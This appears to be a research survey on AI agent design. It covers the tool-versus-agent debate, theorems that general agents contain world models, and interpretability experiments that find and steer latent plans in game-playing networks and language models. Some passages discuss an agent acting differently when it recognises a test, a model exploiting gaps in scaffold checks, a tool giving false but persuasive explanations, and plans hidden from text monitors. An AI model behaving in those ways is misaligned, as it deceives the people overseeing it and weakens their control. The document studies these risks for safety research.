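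The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. A machine using the table looks up what it has observed so far and performs the listed action. The machine could match the behaviour of any agent, yet it predicts nothing, compares nothing and stores no goal.

Such a table is possible only for very small tasks. For an agent that receives 40 yes-or-no observations before acting, the number of possible sequences is

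2 × 2 × ... × 2 (40 times) = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

and the table needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry it would still fit on a large disk. But every further observation doubles the size, and 300 of them would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Three hundred yes-or-no answers carry about as much information as 38 characters of plain text, and the results of a single flight search are much longer than that. Any agent that handles such inputs must therefore compress, by treating many different situations alike. This rules out the table in practice, although it does not show that the compressed form has to include a world model and a search.

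Garrabrant's answer to the counterexample depends on where the table came from, not on its size. If each of its 1.1 trillion entries can hold one of two actions, the number of possible tables has about 331 billion digits, and almost none of them would behave like a competent agent. Somebody or something had to find a good one, and that may have required an agent-like architecture. Even if a program printed every possible table, something would still have to pick out the right one. He therefore conjectures that when people come across a program with agent-like behaviour, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to their attention.

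The conjecture weakens as the causal history gets longer. The Sphex wasp repeats a fixed routine in response to the same stimulus. The wasp may not search for anything, but many routines arose during its evolution, and those that helped wasps survive persisted. An ant colony can also seem to pursue goals, though neither the colony nor the evolution that produced it looks much like an agent with a plan. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like. Counting it this way protects the conjecture, but "search" then covers almost any process that favours some outcomes over others.

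Whether a system searches during training or while it runs also matters for safety. Q-learning is a training method in which a program estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. If training then stops, the result is a fixed policy that works much like a lookup table and does no further searching. Such a policy could still be harmful, but unlike a system that searches while it runs, it could not work out a way round an obstacle that its training had not prepared it for. The conjecture is true of both kinds of system, so an engineer cannot use it to determine which kind is running. That requires looking inside the system. Researchers have since looked for learned planning in networks without a planner module, and have proved theorems about when an agent must contain a world model.

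If the convergence claim holds for the running system, build B would be less reassuring, because an executor good enough to cope with changed fares and full hotels would have become a planner as well, even if the design labels it only an executor. But the claim would also help with interpretability, because researchers would know what to look for in build A.

Supporters of the claim can accept that it concerns which functions a competent system must contain and implies little about how those functions connect to the outside world. For example, an executor that has learned to plan still has no payment card unless someone gives it one.

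### Pressure: separations that do not last

The longest-running version of the pressure claim grew out of a 2012 debate about "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Forum members discussed this criticism under the title *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore.

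Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, and he believed this separation was possible in most or all modern software. Build B's planner is a tool in this sense.

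Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued in part that if you compared a planning tool with an agent, "the insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides". Both would need to model the world, understand what the user wants and find a good plan without checking every possibility. The tool would also have to explain its plan, which is hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If designers instead reward explanations for their effect on the user, the tool can achieve its objective by influencing people, and a false but persuasive explanation might score better than a true one.

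Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with directly. In most cases, he argued, consulting a human takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

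The writer Gwern Branwen developed this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, making everything else instantaneous would only double the speed. As machines get faster, approval therefore takes a larger share of the time. Better machines can also make the human step less useful. In "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

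Gwern also argues that being able to choose its actions helps a system become more intelligent. Such a system can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiments to run, so it should learn faster than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can always do whatever a tool does by refraining from acting.

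The economic argument is more convincing than the other two. The proof concerns only performance, and an agent that can behave like a tool may be much harder to control than a program that can do nothing else. The argument about learning depends on a very broad idea of action. Gwern even counts attention as a kind of agency, although a network can use attention without being able to act in the outside world, for example by paying an airline. A website that let people type in the temperature and then displayed the right setting for their heater would perform the same calculation as a thermostat, but few people would call it an agent. Connecting the calculation to the heater is a separate choice, and commercial pressure affects that choice more directly than the need for intelligence does.

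Training could also remove boundaries that no customer objects to. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a problem gain for a while and then fall behind. Sutton also warns against building in simple ideas about what minds contain, and recommends building in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. Dividing a system into planner, critic and executor looks like building in one of those simple ideas. If so, a single model trained on the whole task should eventually do better, although measured comparisons of one agent with several are a better guide to the present drawbacks of dividing work.

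Sutton's lesson concerns effectiveness, and a designer may reasonably give up some effectiveness for control. The lesson also applies to some divisions more than others. A critic that checks whether a plan makes sense relies on a theory of how to think well, and training may find a better theory. But the 900 euros on a prepaid card is the amount the user is willing to lose, and no amount of computation will find a better value for that limit.

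### What separating prediction from control gives and costs

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) is about the boundary between a trained model and its scaffold, the one that matters most here. The title refers to Descartes' division of mind from body. The model has mainly learned to predict text, while the scaffold determines which tools exist, when to retry a failed step and when to stop. But in an animal's brain, prediction developed to help control the body, and the parts that predict are closely connected to the parts that act.

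The separation lets developers build competent systems quickly, because human writing already contains the solutions and procedures that people worked out by acting. It also gives developers places to intervene, since they can record each tool call, run code in isolation and limit how often the system acts.

One drawback is that the model and scaffold can exchange information only as text. The model cannot take a fact into account if it is left out of the prompt, such as how uncertain an earlier estimate was. Small changes in the prompt's wording or format can also alter what the system does. Safety tests that use a poorly designed scaffold may therefore miss some of a model's capabilities, which a minor fix to the scaffold may later make usable. A model that has learned mostly from records of other people's actions may also misjudge whether its own will succeed, and its errors can accumulate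 over a long task.

The paper compares this arrangement with two alternatives. "Bounded services", such as Bengio's Scientist AI, leave the power to act with humans. Like Karnofsky's tools, they can still do harm by giving persuasive bad advice or encouraging people to approve whatever they recommend. "Integrated agents", the direction LeCun favours, learn more of their control from the results of their actions. They might cope better with disturbances, but they would give outsiders fewer places to inspect or restrict them.

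The most useful reply to the pressure claim in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* is that the boundary exists while the system runs, however the developer trained the model. The scaffold can refuse the model's tool calls even after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Developers can therefore follow the trend towards training models on whole tasks and still keep hard limits on what the models can do.

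The reply is only partial, though. Training of this kind can teach a model when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from errors, all of which the scaffold used to determine. The boundary then remains in the code but controls less. The paper predicts that this drift will continue unless people resist it, and warns that a model trained hard for results may learn to exploit gaps in the scaffold's checks. It bases these predictions on reasoning and earlier research, and does not measure how far the drift has gone.

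The two kinds of pressure thus threaten different parts of build B. Training can turn the executor into a planner without anyone deciding it should, but only people can loosen its hard limits. They may well do so if approving payments becomes tedious or a competitor's system books faster.

### Observations that would test each claim

To test equivalence, researchers could take pairs of systems that perform equally well on ordinary tasks but divide the work differently. They would then put both systems in unfamiliar conditions and intervene, for example by changing the goal halfway through or withdrawing a tool. If the two systems in each pair kept behaving alike and were equally easy to correct, architecture would look like an implementation detail. Consistent differences would count against that claim, provided that the systems ran on the same model with matched budgets.

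Finding world models and search in capable networks of very different designs would support the convergence claim, especially if nobody had built them in. A network that handled new tasks well without either would be evidence against it. Researchers would need to define search before looking for it, because a definition broad enough to include evolution could fit any result. They would also need to show that the network uses these structures to choose actions, rather than just containing them.

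Evidence on the pressure claim has to come from the market as well as the laboratory. If the claim is right, then as systems improve, people will approve a smaller share of consequential actions, executors will receive wider permissions, and firms that keep the separations will lose business to firms that don't. Separations that survived in competitive industries, even though they put firms at a disadvantage, would count against it. Aviation already fits the claim poorly. Gwern doubts that a human pilot overseeing an autopilot makes a flight safer on balance, but airlines still put pilots in the cockpit. He lists regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow the change, and they can evidently keep a person in the loop for a long time.

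## What has been proved about agents and world models

The convergence claim holds that competence forces a system into a certain internal structure. One part of it, whether a capable agent has to contain a world model, has become a mathematical question. In 1970 Conant and Ross Ashby published the good-regulator theorem, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved less than that, because a rule that takes the same action in every state could count as a "model". In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite view, that the world is its own best model and an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

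*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger result for a simplified kind of environment. If an agent does reasonably well at a wide range of goals that take several steps, anyone who can see which action it chooses for each goal can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets better and its goals get longer. The theorem holds however developers trained or built the agent, so it bears on the choice between one model and several.

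### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem has states and actions. For every state and action, there is a probability P that the action leads to a given next state. These transition probabilities make up the world model. The environment must meet several conditions:

- It has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions.
- The probabilities stay the same over time.
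- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent always observes the exact state.

The agent must also be deterministic, so that it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

The Lisbon trip breaks most of these conditions. Fares change, the agent can't see how many rooms a hotel has left, and it can't recover the money it spends on a non-refundable ticket. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other state rules out irreversible actions, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

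A simple goal is to bring about some state or take some action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

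The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60% of the time. A δ of 0 means no agent could do better, and a δ of 1 allows the agent to fail every time. The theorem assumes that one value of δ holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

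### The bound

Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, and the estimate satisfies

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n greater than 1. For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Depth of goals, n | Largest error if δ = 0 | Largest error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
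| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The bound at n = 2 is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability never gives an error above 0.5. At greater depths, the bound is informative even for a poor agent. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but with goals of depth 501 the error is still at most 0.10.

Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. The procedure also treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand event from an impossible one would require testing even a perfect agent on goals with 693 attempts, which have a depth of 1,387. A world model recovered from a capable agent could therefore leave out the rare accidents that a safety check is meant to prevent.

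### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a request for a hotel room succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent can return to the same page and try again. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing the left button and then making ten requests of which at most k succeed, or by pressing the right button and then making ten of which more than k succeed. It cannot influence how many requests succeed, so its only real decision is which button to press.

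If k is 2, the left-hand option has a 38% chance and the right-hand option 62%, so a perfect agent presses the right button. If k is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, and it presses the left one. An observer who raises k one step at a time sees the agent switch buttons when k reaches 3 and estimates the chance of success as 3 out of 10, without seeing any requests. More attempts give a finer estimate, but each adds two steps to the goal because the agent must return to the page and then get a result.

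An imperfect agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely as the better one. It can therefore make a mistake at k = 2 or k = 3, but not at k = 1 or k = 4, where one option has about a 15% chance and the other about 85%. The agent must switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Recovering models from agents that broke the assumptions

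Real agents may do well at most goals and fail completely at a few, in which case δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. To test whether the transition probabilities can still be recovered from such agents, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent had a worst-case δ of 1. The researchers then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the probabilities from the agents' choices.

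The estimates were still fairly accurate on average. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 lowered the latter group's error only to 0.031. The error probably levelled off because the agents themselves had limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times on average, and estimating a 20% chance from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

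These agents planned with an explicit world model that they had learned. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment was a reasonable test of extraction, but it did not test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one anyway.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate across the test goals. This gives some theoretical support to the experiment's result. The new version also covers agents that choose partly at random.

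### Agents concerned only with the next step

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about myopic agents, which pursue only goals that the next state must satisfy. Even if such an agent is optimal for all these goals, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability, so an estimate of one could be wrong by as much as 1.

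Suppose an agent has to press whichever of two buttons is more likely to light a lamp. If it presses the left one, an observer learns only that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one. The chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. The proof uses the case where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

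In a divided system, an executor that makes one specified booking may be close to myopic, so it would need much less of a world model than the planner. But it may still have one, because the theorem shows only that a myopic agent can do without a world model and that its choices wouldn't reveal one. If the executor and the planner run on the same language model, the executor still has whatever that model learned in training.

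### Randomness and hidden states

Language models often choose their words partly at random, and agents built on them seldom see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions.

For agents that act at random, the extension requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would carry no information. The new bound for m attempts, which correspond to goals of depth 2m + 1, is

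error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L / (3m) + 1 / m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, this gives 0.18 for δ = 0, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent. For δ = 0.4 it gives 0.28, compared with 0.13. Randomness weakens the guarantee, but longer goals still reduce the error towards zero.

The same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state, which is surprising, since the agent might not be able to tell where it is. It holds because the goals refer to true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts, so it only has to make the right choice at the start, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge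 of the hidden world. For instance, if every state looks the same, the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the transitions between states.

Nayebi studied goals of this observable kind. Two hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so good performance generally isn't enough to recover the transition probabilities. Good performance does require memory, because the agent has to distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent similarly has only its own history to use, and any information it has about the world is in its memory.

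Cifuentes also narrowed the range of goals at which an agent must be competent. The either-or goals in the original proof cover every order in which successes and failures could occur. The newer proof compares just two sequences, such as one success or three failures in a row. If a perfect agent prefers the single success, the chance of success must be at least about 32%, the value at which the two options are equally likely. For deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, the error in the probabilities inferred this way shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

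### Uneven competence

Richens and colleagues observe that for any δ below 1, sufficiently deep goals make the recovered model as accurate as desired, provided the agent keeps the same δ as the goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that a broad class of imperfect agents cannot meet this condition. If a deterministic agent considers only the current state and its goal, and is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal at which it misses the bound set by δ. Small losses compound over a long task. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to get each step right is 37% as likely to get 100 steps right, and less than 1% as likely to get 500 right.

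They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, concentrating on bottlenecks such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. On the Lisbon trip, accurate predictions about payment may matter far more than accurate predictions about the hotel's photo gallery. For a deterministic agent with δ below 0.5 and goals that involve n attempts, their bound is

error ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

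With 25 attempts and P = 0.5, this is 0.02 for δ = 0 and 0.06 for δ = 0.1. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether it falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. People can therefore use it to find where an agent's knowledge is reliable in an environment they already understand, but not in one they don't.

### From a policy to an architecture

In these theorems, an agent is a policy, and the proofs don't depend on what implements it. Richens and colleagues do not discuss systems made of several models, but the result should extend to them. Builds A, B and C each turn a history and a goal into actions, so each build as a whole has a policy. If that policy is competent enough and the other assumptions hold, anyone who can query it can recover a world model. Dividing a system into several models would change where this information is held,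 but the system would still need it.

No single part of the system would have to hold the whole world model. In build C, the flight sub-agent might capture how quickly fares rise, while the hotel sub-agent captures how quickly rooms fill up. Some of the information could be in files the scaffold stores, where people can read it. In build B, the policy of the whole system also includes the decisions of the person who approves plans. If that person always rejects itineraries with a tight connection, part of the system's world model is in the person's head, and an executor running without approval would not have it.

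The result answers only part of Garrabrant's question, since his agent-like architecture also includes a goal and a search. In the theorem, the agent receives its goal from outside, so the result can't show that the agent stores one. The theorem doesn't require the agent to search either. The giant lookup table would satisfy all the assumptions about the agent if it listed the best action for every history and goal, and its entries would determine the transition probabilities.

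Nayebi comes closer to a result about internal organisation by proving that tasks which fall into separate blocks favour "informational modularity", meaning that the information an agent keeps is separated in a corresponding way. But this result depends on the tasks and concerns information rather than the power to act, so it gives no reason to expect a boundary between planning and execution.

Developers have sometimes avoided explicit world models because accurate ones are hard to learn. Richens and colleagues conclude that this reason is much weaker if every general agent has to learn a world model anyway, and that designs such as LeCun's therefore look more attractive. Their theorem doesn't show that a separate world-model module would be easier to train or safer, though. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that developers can train a policy and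 a world model as separate networks or as one network with shared parameters, and the theorem is compatible with both.

### Information that is present but not readable

Several proposals for safe AI, including the guardrails of Bengio and colleagues, need an accurate world model to check an agent's plans. People may be unable to build one for a domain where the agent is more capable than they are. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent, since it should become more accurate as the agent improves.

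The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but doesn't make it readable. A gambler's complete record of accepted and refused bets might determine the odds they gave every horse, even if they never wrote those odds down. Someone would still have to collect the record and calculate the odds from it.

Recovering the transition probabilities by questioning the agent is feasible in a small environment. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions. If the agent is nearly perfect, about seven well-chosen questions are enough to estimate each probability to the nearest hundredth, or about 14,000 questions in total. But an environment whose states are each described by 40 yes-or-no facts has 1.1 trillion states, and with five actions it has about 6 × 10²⁴ possible transitions. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

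The extraction also relies on the agent pursuing the goals in the questions. An agent that recognised the questions as a test could choose differently. It would then have a high failure rate on those goals, so the theorem would not apply, even if the agent remained competent at everything else.

Even a perfect extraction would leave some questions open. The procedure estimates how the environment works, but a person investigating an agent may be more interested in the agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover the agent's own model, errors included, but only if they assume that the agent has one and acts almost consistently with it. The recovered transition probabilities also don't generally show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Nayebi proves that they cannot determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had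 acted differently, such as whether booking the hotel first would have saved the trip that went over budget.

Researchers can also look for a world model in a network's internal activity. If one network computes the whole policy, the information must be somewhere in that activity. This may uncover knowledge that the agent fails to act on, which studying its choices alone could miss. But it requires access to the network and usually some idea of what to look for. Finding the information still wouldn't show that the network plans with it, because the theorem covers what the policy encodes, not how the agent makes its choices.

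## Experiments that look for plans inside a single network

Researchers have tested whether networks with no planner module still plan. They look for signs of future actions in a network's internal activity, then change that activity to see whether the actions change too. If people could find and edit a plan inside build A's single model, they would gain some of the control that build B gets from a written plan. The results also help people judge the risk that build B's executor turns into a planner.

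### Reading information and showing that a network uses it

As a network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. Researchers run an agent many times and record its activations along with what it did later, such as which way it turned. They then train the probe on part of that record. If the probe can predict the turns in the rest of the record, the activations contain information about those turns.

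The network may still not use that information. The positions of a car's speedometer needle and accelerator pedal both give an idea of how fast it is going, but only moving the pedal changes the speed. Researchers test whether a network uses the information through causal interventions, in which they change selected activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They may set some activations to zero, add a pattern that stands for a different action, or copy in activations from a run on another input (activation patching).

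*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many numbers ahead, although the task needs no planning. A powerful probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers often keep probes simple and compare them with probes that see only the network's input. Interventions need a comparison too, because a large enough disturbance will alter a network's behaviour regardless of what the disturbance represents.

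Probing and intervention can give different answers about the same network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read the puzzle's constraints from the activations, but erasing the patterns that the probes relied on had about as little effect on the solutions as erasing random patterns. Interventions on the network's whole internal state had much larger effects.

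### A network that learned to play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes in an area of eight by eight squares.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it carries activations over from one move to the next. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. This suggested that it was planning, but a large collection of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

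In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and tested several probes on difficult levels. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. Then they changed the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, and counted how often the agent's next action changed to match.

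| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, an intervention counts as a success if the researchers could redirect the move in at least one of the three other directions without obviously ruining the level. Only changing the box directions had a strong effect. The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing the activations it read had even less effect. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network's plan consists mainly of routes for the boxes, which contain most of the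 information needed to solve a level. The probe for these routes identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The changes often didn't last. Once the researchers stopped forcing an inferior plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one. They suspect this happened because they had edited only one square at a time, which left contradictory information about the rest of the board. In any case, editing the plan did not remove the network's tendency to solve the level efficiently. Similarly, if someone crosses a hotel off build A's itinerary without changing the user's request, the model may well put the same hotel back. Anyone who wants to correct an agent this way has to keep intervening or find what makes it prefer one plan to another.

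Knowing the plan also helped the researchers explain some odd behaviour. The agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. An observer who saw only the moves could easily have mistaken this for a fault. But the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and when the researchers gave the network six steps of waiting time at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had evidently learned in training to delay while it worked out its plan.

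### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of network. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They looked for two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Probes given only the activations for one square predicted both concepts far better than probes given the board itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows over the whole board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

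To find out whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues tested it on 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing a box to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

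| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Box goes the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also sent the agent the long way in about three levels out of ten, so the high figures for walking need to be compared with that baseline. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the learned patterns worked about 20 times as often as random ones. The levels were simple and hand-made, and the researchers blocked the short route at every step, so the results show that people can steer the plan but not that a single correction would last.

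The two teams disagreed about whether the network evaluates alternatives. Bush and colleagues found examples in which the network formed a plan for an obvious route that did not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

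A closer look at the mechanism explains much of this disagreement. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could read the plan without a probe. The network's layers contain 96 channels, each a grid matching the board, and 59 of them mark routes. A high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. Clearing what the route channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap arises because there are more route channels, but clearing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

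The network extends routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to develop. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network thus compares alternatives without scoring each finished plan, so whether it "searches" depends on the definition, as did the answer to Garrabrant's question about agent-like architecture. The weights that extend the routes also encode how each move changes a position. This is part of a world model, which the network learned without anyone building it in.

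Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to improve the agent. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls). They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately, but could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the network they studied most closely.

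Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network of a different design. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes similar work by Jenner and colleagues on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Their probes could read the best move several turns ahead from the program's network, and in certain positions the network's choice of move depended on this information.

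These results give the convergence claim limited support. As the claim predicts, training produced planning in networks whose designers had not built in a planner. But the studies used games that reward looking ahead, and Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning one word ahead

Plans are harder to find in language models than in game-playing networks because text has no board on which researchers can draw the planned moves. The search still matters because if a model can plan without writing anything down, people who monitor its text may miss the plan.

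Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for such "latent planning". The model's internal representation of a word must cause it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the city, so this alone wouldn't count as backward planning.

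The experiments tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. When the correct article was "a", all five models were right at least 80% of the time. When it was "an", the two smallest never wrote it, the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In a similar task, some could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

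Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, additional networks that re-express part of a model's activity as "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, including for the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Multiplying random features did not produce this improvement. When the right answer was "a", zeroing or multiplying the concept features had little effect, probably because the models write "a" by default and writing it doesn't require a plan.

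Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of planning in the choice between "is" and "are" before a number. They use this to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and plans nothing, since a phrase such as "is 1" is much less likely to be a unit. Their answer is persuasive, but the plan reaches only one word ahead.

Rhyming couplets require more foresight, because it helps to choose the last word first and build the line towards it. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed its second line correctly about 60% of the time. The researchers then turned down the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up those for a different one. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning.

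They found no strong sign of backward planning. If the model had built the line towards the new rhyme, the line without its last word should have made that rhyme easier to complete. But the steered model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line. It seemed to write most of the line first and then find a word that rhymed. The larger models sometimes prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night".

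An earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues found backward planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" influenced both the last word and the words that led up to it. The absence of backward planning in Qwen-3 therefore doesn't show that larger or differently trained models lack it.

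### Plans that can be read but have no effect

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used the same kind of task to ask where in the text a model keeps information about the coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They focused mainly on the line break, the last point before the model begins its second line.

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than a probe one word later. This could mean that these models choose a rhyme before they start the line. To test this, Ma and Rui used activation patching. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and another was the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the run with "fear" into the run with "fright" and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table gives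 the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
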